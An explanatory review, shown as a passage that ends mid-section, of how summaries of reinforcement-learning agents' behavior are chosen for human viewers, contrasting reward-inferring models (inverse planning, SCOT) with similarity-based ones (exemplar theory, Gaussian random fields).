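# Reward-inferring and similarity-based user models in summaries of agent behavior

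## What a behavior summary asks of its viewer

A behavior summary shows a person what an artificial agent does in a few situations, so that the person can anticipate what it will do in others. The agent may be a program that plays a game, a robot, or a system that recommends medication. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) presented making such summaries as a research problem within explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Most earlier work in that field explained a single decision after the fact. Amir and colleagues wanted an account of the agent's overall behavior that a person could study before the agent acts.

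Some methods pick the examples by simulating the person who will see them. This requires an assumption about how people reason from examples, and researchers have mainly used two. A reward-inferring viewer works out the agent's goal from the examples, then predicts the agent's actions by planning toward that goal. A similarity-based viewer predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states, without considering its goal. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared the two in computer simulations and a study with 147 people, reported in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. Much of the direct evidence on which to choose still comes from that one paper.

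### The agent, and why a person sees so little of it

One of the agents in the paper moves around a nine-by-nine board of colored tiles, which is simple enough to illustrate the field's basic terms. A *state* is a situation in which the agent has to act. Here it is the tile the agent stands on, so there are 81 states. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as step to the right. The *transition* function gives the state that follows each action in each state. Transitions on this board involve no chance, but in other settings the function gives probabilities. *Features* are the properties that describe a state, and the basic description of a tile is its color, one of five. Each color has a *reward*, a number that scores the agent for being on a tile of that color. Lage and colleagues assigned rewards of 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 to the colors at random.

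The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action in every state. It can be pictured as 81 arrows, one per tile. The researchers computed the policy that maximizes total reward over time, where each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%. A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states with the agent's action in each. The viewer sees the colors and some of the arrows, but not the rewards.

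Eighty-one arrows would fit on a page, but another agent in the same paper, which treats simulated HIV patients, has far too many states to print or read. Its state consists of six biomarkers, and its four actions are the on/off combinations of two drugs. Dividing each biomarker into only ten levels already gives a million states. Amir and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, whose decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the output of many sensors. Even a very experienced driver has never encountered or imagined many of the possible combinations.

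Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue that watching an agent at work is a poor alternative to a summary because much of what it does is dull (their example is a car that sits in traffic for an hour). People who have to watch long recordings may give up, or stop paying attention just before an important moment. Giving people the agent's design and letting them work out its behavior does not help much either. Amir and colleagues cite research that found that people's mental models of the systems they use are incomplete and unstable, and that people are poor at "running" these models to predict what a system will do.

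A summary shows its viewer only a small number of examples. In their simulations, Lage and colleagues showed 24 of the board's 81 states, which left the viewer to fill in the arrows for the other 57. For the HIV agent, they used 24 states in simulation but only 12 with human participants, because the summary had to fit on one page. People look at a summary mostly to learn about the states it leaves out, because someone who must choose between two agents, work beside one, or decide how far to let it act alone will encounter it in situations the summary didn't show.

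### The reconstruction objective

Lage and colleagues write the choice of examples as an optimization problem:

$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's true policy, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all state-action pairs that demonstrate it. On the board, these are all 81 tiles with their arrows. The summary $T$ is a selection of $k$ pairs from $\mathcal{D}$, where $k$ is the budget. $M$ is a model of the viewer, a procedure that takes a summary and returns an action for every state. The reconstruction $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$ is the full policy that this viewer derives from $T$, and $\rho$ measures how similar it is to $\pi^*$. The goal is to find the summary of size $k$ from which a viewer who reasons like $M$ would best recover what the agent does.

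The designer can query the policy and choose the similarity measure, and the page or the viewer's patience sets the budget. But $M$ stands for a person, and Lage and colleagues call their candidates for it hypotheses about how humans generalize. A small example shows why the choice of hypothesis matters. Suppose the summary shows the agent stepping right from a gray tile onto a blue one, and the viewer must predict its action on another gray tile, which has a blue tile to its left. A viewer who infers a reward concludes that blue is worth reaching and predicts a step left. A viewer who goes by similarity, and judges it by the color of the tile the agent is on, recalls that the agent went right on gray and predicts a step right. An algorithm that chose the example for the first viewer would therefore mislead the second.

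The maximization in the formula yields a summary for any $M$, even one that does not resemble human thinking, and $\rho$ then measures the quality of the simulated viewer's reconstruction. A high score is therefore evidence about people only to the extent that people reason like $M$.

The extraction model is the $M$ that the algorithm uses to choose the summary, and it represents how the designer assumes a viewer will reason. The reconstruction model is the reasoning that a viewer, real or simulated, actually applies to the summary. In simulation, a researcher can set both models and deliberately create a mismatch between them, as Lage and colleagues did. With a human viewer, the designer controls only the extraction model.

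Both candidates for $M$ have counterparts in machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) models the reward-inferring viewer by computing a reward function under which the observed behavior is optimal or nearly so. Imitation learning (IL) models the similarity-based viewer by using examples to learn a direct mapping from states to actions.

### Machine teaching

*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the general form of this objective as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. This reverses ordinary machine learning, which starts from examples and looks for an unknown answer.

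Choosing examples well can greatly reduce how many a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner who must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where every point below the threshold is negative and every point above it is positive. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of a thousand to place the threshold to within 0.001. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, one just below it and one just above. A summary of 12 or 24 states looks promising because well-chosen states may likewise replace a great many arbitrary ones.

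However, the gain depends on knowing the learner, as another example from Zhu and colleagues shows. The teacher wants to convey the line $y = 2x$ and shows one point on it, (1, 2). A learner who uses ordinary least squares gets the correct slope, 2. A learner who uses ridge regression, which penalizes large slopes, gets a slope of 1 if the penalty weight is 1. The teacher can correct for this by showing the point (1, 4) instead, which is off the line but gives the ridge learner a slope of 2.

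The designer of a behavior summary cannot use that remedy, since every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ shows the action that the agent really takes. The designer can only pick a different true example. The point (10, 20), for instance, gives the ridge learner a slope of about 1.98. But the designer has to know that the learner uses ridge regression to know that a different example is needed. Zhu and colleagues say that the key with a human student is to assume a cognitive model, so the designer is in a weaker position than the teacher in their examples, who can look up the learner's algorithm.

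### Two measures of success

Lage and colleagues graded reconstructions in two ways. The first was reconstruction accuracy, the share of states outside the summary in which the reconstruction gives the agent's true action. The second was the difference in value between the true policy and the reconstruction, where a policy's value is the total reward an agent can expect to collect by following it. For the board, they simulated each policy for ten steps from every tile and took the absolute difference between the two values. A better reconstruction has higher accuracy and a smaller difference in value.

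The measures can disagree in both directions, as two imagined reconstructions of the board agent show:

- From many tiles, right-then-up and up-then-right reach the 100-point color equally fast over tiles of equal reward; the agent goes one way and the reconstruction the other, so accuracy is low and the difference in value is zero.
- The reconstruction is right on 56 of the 57 unseen tiles, but on the last one, which most routes cross, it steps onto a −100 tile; accuracy is 98% and the difference in value is large.

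Another reason to report both measures is that either one alone would favor one of the two algorithms Lage and colleagues built. The algorithm for similarity-based viewers directly maximizes accuracy, while the one for reward-inferring viewers works indirectly toward a small difference in value. With human viewers, they could use only accuracy, because a person who predicts the action in a handful of states has not supplied a complete policy to run. To keep cases like the first one above out of the human test, they used only tiles on which a single action was best.

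### Summaries that simulate no viewer

A designer can also leave $M$ out altogether and show the states that matter most to the agent's success. HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm of Amir and Amir, does this with Q-values. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action:

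$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS gives a turn in a city a low importance score if the next turn would get the car there at about the same time, and a highway exit a high score because missing it means a long detour. It runs the agent in simulation, keeps the highest-scoring states, and shows each in a short clip with what came before and after. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also compares states with each other so that the clips do not all show the same kind of scene. In both methods, a state's importance score does not depend on the viewer. The reconstruction objective instead chooses states by how much they help the viewer predict what the agent will do in other states, so a low-scoring state can be worth showing if the viewer can infer a lot from it, and a high-scoring one may be redundant.

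The human studies of HIGHLIGHTS tested how well people choose between agents, rather than how well they reconstruct an agent's behavior. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time, and asked which agent should play on their behalf. People picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and much more often than with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. These are good results for choosing between agents, but participants in both experiments never had to predict what an agent would do in a new state. Amir and Amir list action prediction among the tests still to be done. They also concede that, because the importance scores come from the agent's own Q-values,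 a poor agent's scores may miss states that people would consider important.

Importance has nonetheless become the more common basis for summaries. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learn from reward, with a 2024 cutoff. He counts 29 works on policy summaries and 88 that make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree. Thirteen of the 29 show sequences of behavior and eight show single critical states. By his descriptions, only three of the 13, all from 2019, deal with a model of the viewer. Two are by Lage and colleagues and one is by Huang, Held and colleagues.

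HIGHLIGHTS is the method that new ones are usually compared against. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) asked people to identify the stronger of two agents, and got better results by showing them states where the agents disagree than by using HIGHLIGHTS, which summarizes each agent separately. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which tests written summaries of policies, treats HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a standard benchmark. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as its baseline partly because it takes little compute and runs on a highway-driving task that is too complex for some other summary methods. Low compute requirements may explain some of its popularity. None of these papers tests importance against a viewer model on the task of predicting actions.

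$M$ is still present when the algorithm leaves it out. A person who watches five Pac-Man clips and then has to guess the agent's next move extrapolates somehow, whether or not the designer had a theory of how. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) presents importance and reconstruction as two directions for research, and names as a key challenge for reconstruction that nobody knows how people generalize from demonstrations. In the paper's example, the operator of a search-and-rescue robot looks at a summary of its behavior. She might try to work out what the robot is rewarded for, or she might simply learn which action goes with which kind of scene. The right examples to show her depend on how she uses them.

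## The view that viewers infer a reward and plan from it

If the operator correctly infers what the robot is rewarded for, she can predict what it will do in places unlike any in the summary. Suppose the summary shows the robot only in dry office corridors, and it later comes to a flooded stairwell. If she has learned how much reward the robot gets for finding a person and how much it loses through damage, she can work out whether it will go down.

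A reward is also a much shorter description than a policy. On the board of colored tiles, five numbers determine the best action on all 81 tiles, and they would do the same on a new board with the same colors in other places. A viewer who has worked out those numbers, or close enough approximations, does not need most of the arrows. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used this property in a model of human reasoning. Once the model has inferred an agent's goal, it can predict what the agent will do in a new situation or after the constraints of its environment change.

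People also seem to reason about goals without prompting. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Onlookers wonder whether she changed her mind or had just finished an errand. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* also reviews infant studies, which suggest that this habit starts early. Infants between six and twelve months old who watch a shape move toward a goal expect it to keep taking the most efficient route, even when the surroundings change. If people make sense of movement this way, a summary built for reward-inferring viewers relies on something they already do well.

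### Goal inference in mazes

*Inverse planning* is the name that Baker and colleagues give to this kind of reasoning. The observer has a rough idea of how an agent with a given goal would act, and runs it backward from the actions to the goal. They write it as Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

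The left side is the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the actions. The first factor on the right is the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal. For this factor, the model assumes that every move carries a penalty and that the agent usually, though not always, takes the path with the smallest total penalty. The last factor is the probability of the goal before the observer saw any actions. To predict the agent's next actions, the model computes what the agent would do under each goal and weights the results by the goals' probabilities.

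In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched a dot, introduced as an intelligent alien, move through a maze with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the alien went around a wall with a gap, people gave a low rating to the goal it could have reached faster through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path did not lower that goal's rating. People were considering the routes the alien could have taken but did not, and the algorithm described below relies on the same kind of evidence.

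The best version of the model, in which the agent occasionally changes its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings. A crude rule that looks only at the last move, and assumes the agent is heading for whatever it just moved toward, did almost as well, at 0.96. The two disagreed mainly on trials where the earlier part of the path mattered, and there people's ratings followed the model. In the second experiment, again with 16 people, participants saw a finished path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

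The third experiment comes closest to a behavior summary. Its 23 participants watched up to four example paths by the same alien, and after each one they rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. One path led straight to the goal, and the other made a detour through a particular spot. People came to expect the detour when the examples had passed through that spot for no visible reason. If a wall explained the detour in the examples, they expected the direct path. A model that allowed the agent one hidden stop along the way had a correlation of 0.96 with these ratings, compared with 0.54 for the last-move rule, which Baker and colleagues had extended to make predictions.

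The result with the wall is the most useful one here. Those examples also passed through a common spot, so a viewer who merely expected the alien to go where it had gone before would have predicted the detour, but Baker and colleagues did not test a similarity-based viewer as a rival model. Their participants' task was also easy, because the instructions told them that the aliens were intelligent, the screen showed the final goal, and each maze was small enough to take in at a glance. A goal in these experiments was a place, so participants did not have to infer how strongly an agent prefers one kind of ground to another, which a viewer of the colored board has to do.

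### Feature counts and the simulated viewer

Lage and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, following a method that Huang, Held and colleagues built on the same assumption in 2017. They treat the reward of a state as a weighted sum of its features, $R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$. For a tile on the board, $\phi(s)$ is a list of five numbers, with a 1 for the tile's color and a 0 for the other four colors. The weights $w$ are the rewards for the five colors.

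The basic quantity is the *discounted feature expectation* of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterward:

$$\mu_{\pi}^{(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\phi(s_t) \;\Big|\; \pi,\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big]$$

This is a count of how much of each feature the agent will encounter, in which later encounters count for less. On the board, $\gamma$ is 0.95. An agent that starts on gray, moves to another gray tile and then to blue collects $1 + 0.95 = 1.95$ units of gray and $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ units of blue. Multiplying each count by the reward weight for its color and adding the results gives the Q-value of the action. One can therefore compare two actions by their lists of counts, and the only unknowns are the weights.

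The simulated viewer is *maximum-entropy IRL*, a method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It searches for weights that would lead a planning agent to the same feature counts as the trajectories in the summary. Usually many different weights would do that, so the method chooses among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which favors the probability distribution with the fewest assumptions beyond the evidence. In Lage and colleagues' version, the viewer adjusts its weights for at most 100 rounds and stops early if they hardly change. It then plans with the final weights to produce the reconstruction $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$.

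Trying every possible summary on this viewer to find the best one is impractical, because there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to choose 24 tiles out of 81, and each would require its own round of IRL. Lage and colleagues instead use a method that never runs the viewer.

### All the rewards that fit a policy

That method comes from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018). Behavior never identifies a single reward. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best actions the same. The method therefore aims to convey the agent's *behavioral equivalence class*, the set of all weights under which the agent's policy is optimal, rather than the exact reward. A viewer who infers any of these weights should predict the agent correctly.

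The class has a simple geometric form, which Ng and Russell had worked out in 2000. Whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and not some alternative $b$, the feature counts that follow $a$ must be worth at least as much as those that follow $b$:

$$w^{\top}\big(\mu_{\pi}^{(s,a)} - \mu_{\pi}^{(s,b)}\big) \geq 0$$

The possible feature weights form a space with one axis per feature. The inequality restricts the weights to a *halfspace*, the region on one side of a flat surface through the origin. A full policy gives one such inequality for every alternative in every state, and the equivalence class is the region that satisfies all of them. A summary gives only the inequalities from the choices it shows, so the region that satisfies them contains the class and is usually larger. The summary is complete when the two regions are the same.

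An example with two kinds of ground makes this concrete. Leave out discounting, let each step on grass have a weight of −1, and call the unknown cost of a step on mud $m$. The viewer sees the agent make three choices between routes to the same place:

| Route taken | Route rejected | Inequality | Cost of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grass | 1 grass, 1 mud | $-4 \geq -1 - m$ | at least 3 |
| 1 grass, 1 mud | 6 grass | $-1 - m \geq -6$ | at most 5 |
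| 3 grass | 1 grass, 1 mud | $-3 \geq -1 - m$ | at least 2 |

The choice in the last row looks informative, since it shows the agent going out of its way to avoid mud. But a viewer who knows that mud costs at least 3 learns nothing from hearing that it costs at least 2. That halfspace is redundant, and a summary for this viewer can leave it out. The other two choices place the cost between 3 and 5. (Fixing grass at −1 only sets the scale. Without it, the viewer would learn that mud is between three and five times as bad as grass.)

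Suppose the agent must choose between 8 grass steps and a route with 1 grass and 1 mud. The muddy route costs at most 6, so the viewer can predict that the agent will take it, although no example showed that choice. If the grass route has 5 steps, the viewer can't tell, because the answer depends on whether mud costs more or less than 4. If the agent faces a choice that depends on this somewhere on the map, the policy supplies another halfspace, and a complete summary has to show it. If it never does, a viewer who settles on 3.5 and one who settles on 4.5 will make the same predictions everywhere on the map.

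They could still disagree on a different map. The equivalence class guarantees correct predictions only in the environment that produced it, whereas this view was attractive because it promised predictions in unfamiliar places. A smaller problem occurs at the edges of the region. If a viewer infers a penalty of exactly 3 for mud, then 4 grass steps and the muddy route have the same total penalty, and the viewer may guess the wrong one. Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the class will do, provided they don't give every state the same reward, but at the edges this also depends on how the viewer breaks ties.

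Their own illustration shows that how much a viewer can infer from an example depends on where it starts. In a grid of six cells, one of them grey, the exit is in the top left corner. From the top right corner, the agent walks around the grey cell to the exit. Counting start and exit, this route covers five white cells, while the direct route covers two white cells and one grey. For the detour to be optimal, grey must be at least 3 times as bad as white without discounting, or 2.539 times as bad with $\gamma = 0.9$. A trajectory from this corner conveys the whole equivalence class. From another optimal trajectory they show, which starts elsewhere, a viewer can infer only that neither color has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white.

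### Choosing the trajectories

Brown and Niekum call their algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT. It looks for a small set of trajectories that together show every halfspace the viewer needs:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the agent's reward, and the feature expectations of every action.
2. Write down the halfspaces for every state and every alternative action.
3. Remove the redundant ones. The algorithm leaves out one halfspace at a time and uses linear programming to check whether the others already imply it.
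4. Run the policy from every possible starting state, and record which of the remaining halfspaces each trajectory shows.
5. Pick the trajectory that shows the most, then the one that adds the most new halfspaces, and so on until none is missing.

In the grass-and-mud example, step 3 discards the halfspace produced by the choice of 3 grass steps. Step 5 then picks trajectories that contain the other two choices, or a single trajectory if one contains both.

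Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with a method that Cakmak and Lopes published in 2012, which estimates the size of the remaining region from random points and picks trajectories that shrink it. On 20 random nine-by-nine boards with eight features, SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, which took about a second. An IRL learner given these pairs chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The older method, with ten million random points, took nearly three hours and stopped after about eight pairs, and its learner was wrong in 19% of states. One reason it stopped early is that an agent may have two equally good actions in a state. When the examples show both, the remaining region becomes flat, so its volume is zero and the older method stops even if there is more to learn.

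SCOT also has a theoretical guarantee, with a factor of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. For greedy covering, this factor normally means that a fixed number of picks covers at least 63% as many halfspaces as the best set of the same size. Brown and Niekum instead present it as a bound on the number of demonstrations, but the number of picks needed to cover everything can exceed the minimum by a larger factor. The theorem is stated for demonstrations without errors and for learners that use Bayesian IRL, policy matching or maximum-likelihood IRL. Lage and colleagues simulated a viewer that uses maximum-entropy IRL, so the guarantee does not directly cover it.

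SCOT normally runs until it has covered every halfspace, but a summary for people has a fixed size, so Lage and colleagues limited the number of trajectories it could choose. For example, a 24-state summary made of four-state trajectories has room for six trajectories. SCOT stops when it reaches the limit, even if it hasn't covered every halfspace. If it finishes early, they fill the remaining space with random trajectories.

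Stopping SCOT early can leave out halfspaces that matter in many states, because SCOT counts halfspaces and ignores how many states depend on each. It may pick a trajectory that settles two tiles over one that settles half the board. The similarity measure $\rho$ cannot rank two incomplete summaries, because in this method it is infinite if the viewer's reward falls inside the equivalence class and zero otherwise. Random filler is less of a problem, though it adds nothing for an ideal reward-inferring viewer who already has all the halfspaces. A person who missed the point of an earlier example might benefit from another one, but the algorithm does not choose filler for that purpose. SCOT needed only about 17 pairs for boards with eight features, so a 24-state summary of a board with five may well contain some filler.

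### Starting from what the viewer already believes

SCOT assumes the viewer starts with no idea of the agent's reward, but real viewers have expectations. Someone who already assumes that the penalty for mud is at least 3 needs to see only the trajectory in which the agent crosses it to avoid 6 grass steps. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein build such expectations into the selection in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short workshop paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

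Their simulated viewer knows the states, the actions and the transitions, but not the reward. The viewer's belief is a probability distribution over possible rewards, which Bayesian IRL updates after each demonstration. Bayesian IRL is slow because it normally has to recompute Q-values at every step. Choudhury and colleagues use a recent algorithm called ValueWalk, which cuts the cost by searching over Q-values directly. They draw a set of $n$ rewards $\tilde{R}_1, \dots, \tilde{R}_n$ from the viewer's current belief and score each action the agent might demonstrate:

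$$R_E(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a \mid s, \tilde{R}_i)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the action under the agent's true reward $R^*$, and the denominator is the probability the viewer currently assigns to it. If the agent would take an action with probability 0.9 and the viewer expects it with probability 0.3, the score is 3. If the viewer also expects it with probability 0.9, the score is 1. A planner then looks for the course of action with the highest total score over a set number of steps, and this becomes the demonstration. It tends to go through states where the agent's behavior would surprise the viewer.

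The evidence for the method is slight. In their abstract, Choudhury and colleagues claim significant improvements over baseline methods in policy loss (how much reward the viewer's reconstructed policy loses) and in the accuracy of the rewards drawn from the viewer's belief, but the paper does not name the baselines or give any numbers. Its only illustration uses a small grid with three goals of different value to compare the viewer's belief after ordinary expert demonstrations with the belief after the selected ones. They leave comparison with existing machine-teaching methods and tests with people to future work. A designer must also supply the prior, and one who guesses wrong about what viewers already believe may leave out the example they most need.

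Viewers may also assume that the examples in a summary were chosen to be informative. Brown and Niekum built a learner that makes this assumption about its teacher. It evaluates each possible reward by whether a teacher with that reward would have shown these examples or better ones. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. A person who makes the same assumption could learn more from well-chosen examples, but might also look for meaning in random filler.

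### What the view demands of a person

A person can assume that the agent has a goal and still fail to reconstruct its policy. One reason is that the person may describe the world with the wrong features. A viewer of the grass-and-mud agent might consider only the number of steps. The agent takes 4 steps when it could have taken 2, which suggests that it likes long routes, but then takes 2 when it could have taken 6, which suggests the opposite. Only a weight of zero on steps fits both choices, and that weight predicts nothing. People are likely to choose the wrong features when a display offers several plausible ones. Some of the people who saw the colored board thought that the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although Lage and colleagues had told them in the instructions that its behavior depended only on color.

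Even with the right features, a viewer may not look for a single fixed reward. In the first two maze experiments, the model that best matched people's judgments let the agent change its goal along the way. A viewer who sees the agent avoid mud and later cross it could likewise decide that it changed its mind, whereas SCOT assumes the viewer will conclude that the penalty for mud is between 3 and 5. Some agents' behavior fits no consistent reward. A poorly trained agent might take 4 grass steps to avoid mud in one place and cross mud elsewhere to save a single step. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for some errors of this kind, but SCOT's halfspaces rest on the assumption that every action in the summary is optimal. That assumption is awkward for people who study a summary to find an agent's weaknesses.

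The viewer also has to know how actions change the state. Each halfspace compares what the agent did with what would have happened if it had acted differently, but the summary shows only what it did. On a board, people can see where another route leads. With the simulated HIV patients, they would have to know how six biomarkers respond over time to drugs that the agent did not give. Lage and colleagues expected this to make reward inference harder for people in the HIV task. Even their simulated viewer could not work with the raw biomarkers and needed an explicit table of transitions, which they made by sorting the patients' states into 100 clusters.

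Finally, even someone who knows all five color rewards has to plan an arrow for each tile by comparing routes of different lengths over tiles of different value. With the discount on the board, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away counts for about 60, and a few bad tiles on the way may cancel its advantage over a nearby reward of 10. A computer does this calculation for every tile, but people are more likely to get it wrong as routes get longer and chance plays a part. Amir and colleagues cite research on how badly people "run" their mental models, which also suggests this. Baker and colleagues leave open whether observers apply a general theory of rational action or use their own planning in reverse. If they use their own planning, a person who would plan badly in the agent's place may also misjudge the agent's goal. The maze experiments hardly tested this, because their participants could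 see the shortest path.

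## The view that viewers copy the action from similar states

A similarity-based viewer can also predict an agent's action, but without planning. Suppose he sees a new HIV patient as six bars on a chart. He looks through the summary for the patient whose bars are most similar and guesses that the agent will give the same drugs. He doesn't have to know what the agent is trying to achieve, or what either drug does to the bars.

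The best argument for this hypothesis is that viewers can match states even when they cannot plan. A viewer who cannot tell how a drug changes the biomarkers cannot use inferred rewards to plan, but can still copy the action from a similar state. Matching can also handle agents that pursue no consistent goal. If an agent avoids mud in one place and crosses it in another, a reward-inferring viewer has to explain the difference, while a similarity-based viewer only has to copy the action from whichever example is closer to the new state.

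This viewer has little evidence to use when a state is unlike the examples. When the search-and-rescue robot reaches the flooded stairwell, he looks for the dry corridor that most resembles it and predicts that the robot will do what it did there, even if the match is poor.

### Exemplar theory

Lage and colleagues based their choice of model on the exemplar theory of classification from psychology. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item by recalling particular items they have seen before that resemble it, and relying on the categories of those items.

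The main rival was prototype theory, in which people form an impression of the average member of a category and compare new items with it. Its best evidence was that people classify an average pattern they have never seen almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on. Medin and Schaffer argued that memory for individual items could produce the same result, because the average pattern resembles many of those items. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, their theory fit the data better than a class of theories that includes prototype theory.

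To apply the theory to a summary, treat each action as a category and each example as a remembered item. Similarity on a single property is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and the overall similarity of two states is the product of these numbers. The probability that the viewer predicts action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \text{sim}(s, s_i)}{\sum_{i} \text{sim}(s, s_i)}$$

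where the sum on top covers the examples that show action $a$ and the sum below covers all of them. Consider three tiles from a colored board, each described by its own color and the colors to its left and right:

| Tile | Color on the left | Own color | Color on the right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | gray | gray | blue | right |
| Second example | blue | red | gray | left |
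| Unseen tile | blue | gray | gray | ? |

The first example differs from the unseen tile in two properties and the second in one. If every mismatch has a similarity of 0.2, the first example scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the second 0.2, so the viewer predicts a step left with a probability of 83%. But another viewer may look mostly at a tile's own color and hardly notice its neighbors. If a mismatch in a neighbor has a similarity of 0.9 for this viewer, the first example scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second still 0.2, so the viewer predicts a step right with a probability of 80%. Two people who follow the same rule and see the same examples can therefore make opposite predictions. Medin and Schaffer represent such selective attention as a change in the similarity values.

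Because the theory multiplies similarities, a single close match can count for more than several loose ones. If each mismatch has a value of 0.2, two examples that each differ from the unseen state in two properties have a combined score of 0.08, while one example that differs in one property and another that differs in three have a combined score of 0.208. One important difference can also outweigh any number of resemblances. Medin and Schaffer point out that nobody classifies a mannequin as a human being, despite their many similarities.

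The theory has good support as an account of how people sort shapes and faces, but whether people treat an agent's actions as categories is a separate question. A person who watches something act may think about its goals, as participants apparently did in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's maze experiments.

### Habit and planning

The other psychological source is research on how animals and people choose their own actions. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) distinguishes two ways. Under *model-based* control, an animal works out the consequences of each action step by step and picks the action that leads to the best result. Under *model-free* control, it looks up a stored value that it has learned for each action from past rewards. This value is a single number and contains no information about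 what the reward was.

Experiments with rats show the difference. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food dispenser to get a pellet. The researchers then make the pellets less appealing, for instance by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn anything new. After moderate training, rats press much less, which suggests they had the pellet in mind. After extensive training on a single lever, they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

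A similar test could tell the two kinds of viewer apart. Suppose a viewer of the colored board learns, after studying the summary, that blue tiles no longer have value to the agent. A reward-inferring viewer would predict different routes, while a similarity-based viewer would have no reason to change any prediction.

The model-free system looks up a stored value, which inevitably takes less time and fewer resources than planning (Kool et al., 2018). A viewer who has a dozen predictions to make might well prefer the model-free system.

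However, this research concerns an individual's own choices. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the people in it learn by interacting with the world directly, and say only that people may use similar approaches to infer the actions of others. Some details of the theory make this extrapolation less secure. A rat stores how much reward an action has brought it, but the viewer of a summary receives no reward and would have to store the agent's actions instead. Habits also take time to form. In the simulations of Daw and colleagues, the model-based system was the more certain of the two early in training, because it can apply each new experience to its estimates for every state at once. A viewer who has seen 12 or 24 examples is more like a rat at the start of training than one at the end.

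The theory also does not imply that people will fall back on habit whenever a task is complicated. Rats that could perform two different actions for two different foods remained sensitive to the loss of a food's value even after extensive training. Daw and colleagues explain that in this task each action and state gets a smaller share of the rat's experience, and planning makes better use of scarce experience. But each extra step their simulated planner looks ahead adds to its uncertainty, so the theory gives some reason to expect people to look up answers when a plan would have to be long. The theory also assumes that the planner can learn what its actions lead to, which a viewer of the HIV summary has little chance to do.

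### How actions spread through a graph

In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, a short paper that preceded their main study, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) introduced what they believed to be the first method for choosing summaries for a similarity-based viewer. Their simulated viewer is a *Gaussian random field*, which Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) developed in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. It addresses a common problem in machine learning, where someone has labeled a few items by hand and wants labels for many others. The viewer of a summary has the same problem, because the summary gives the actions for a few states and the viewer must infer the rest.

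The method represents every state, shown or unseen, as a node in a graph. The weight of the edge between two states comes from a *kernel*, a function $v$ that gives a large number when their features are similar and a small number when they are not. Suppose for now that there are only two actions, 1 and 0. Each state in the summary keeps its true action as its label. Each unseen state gets a number $f$ between 0 and 1, and the method chooses these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible:

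$$E(f) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s,\, s'} v\big(\phi(s), \phi(s')\big)\, \big(f(s) - f(s')\big)^2$$

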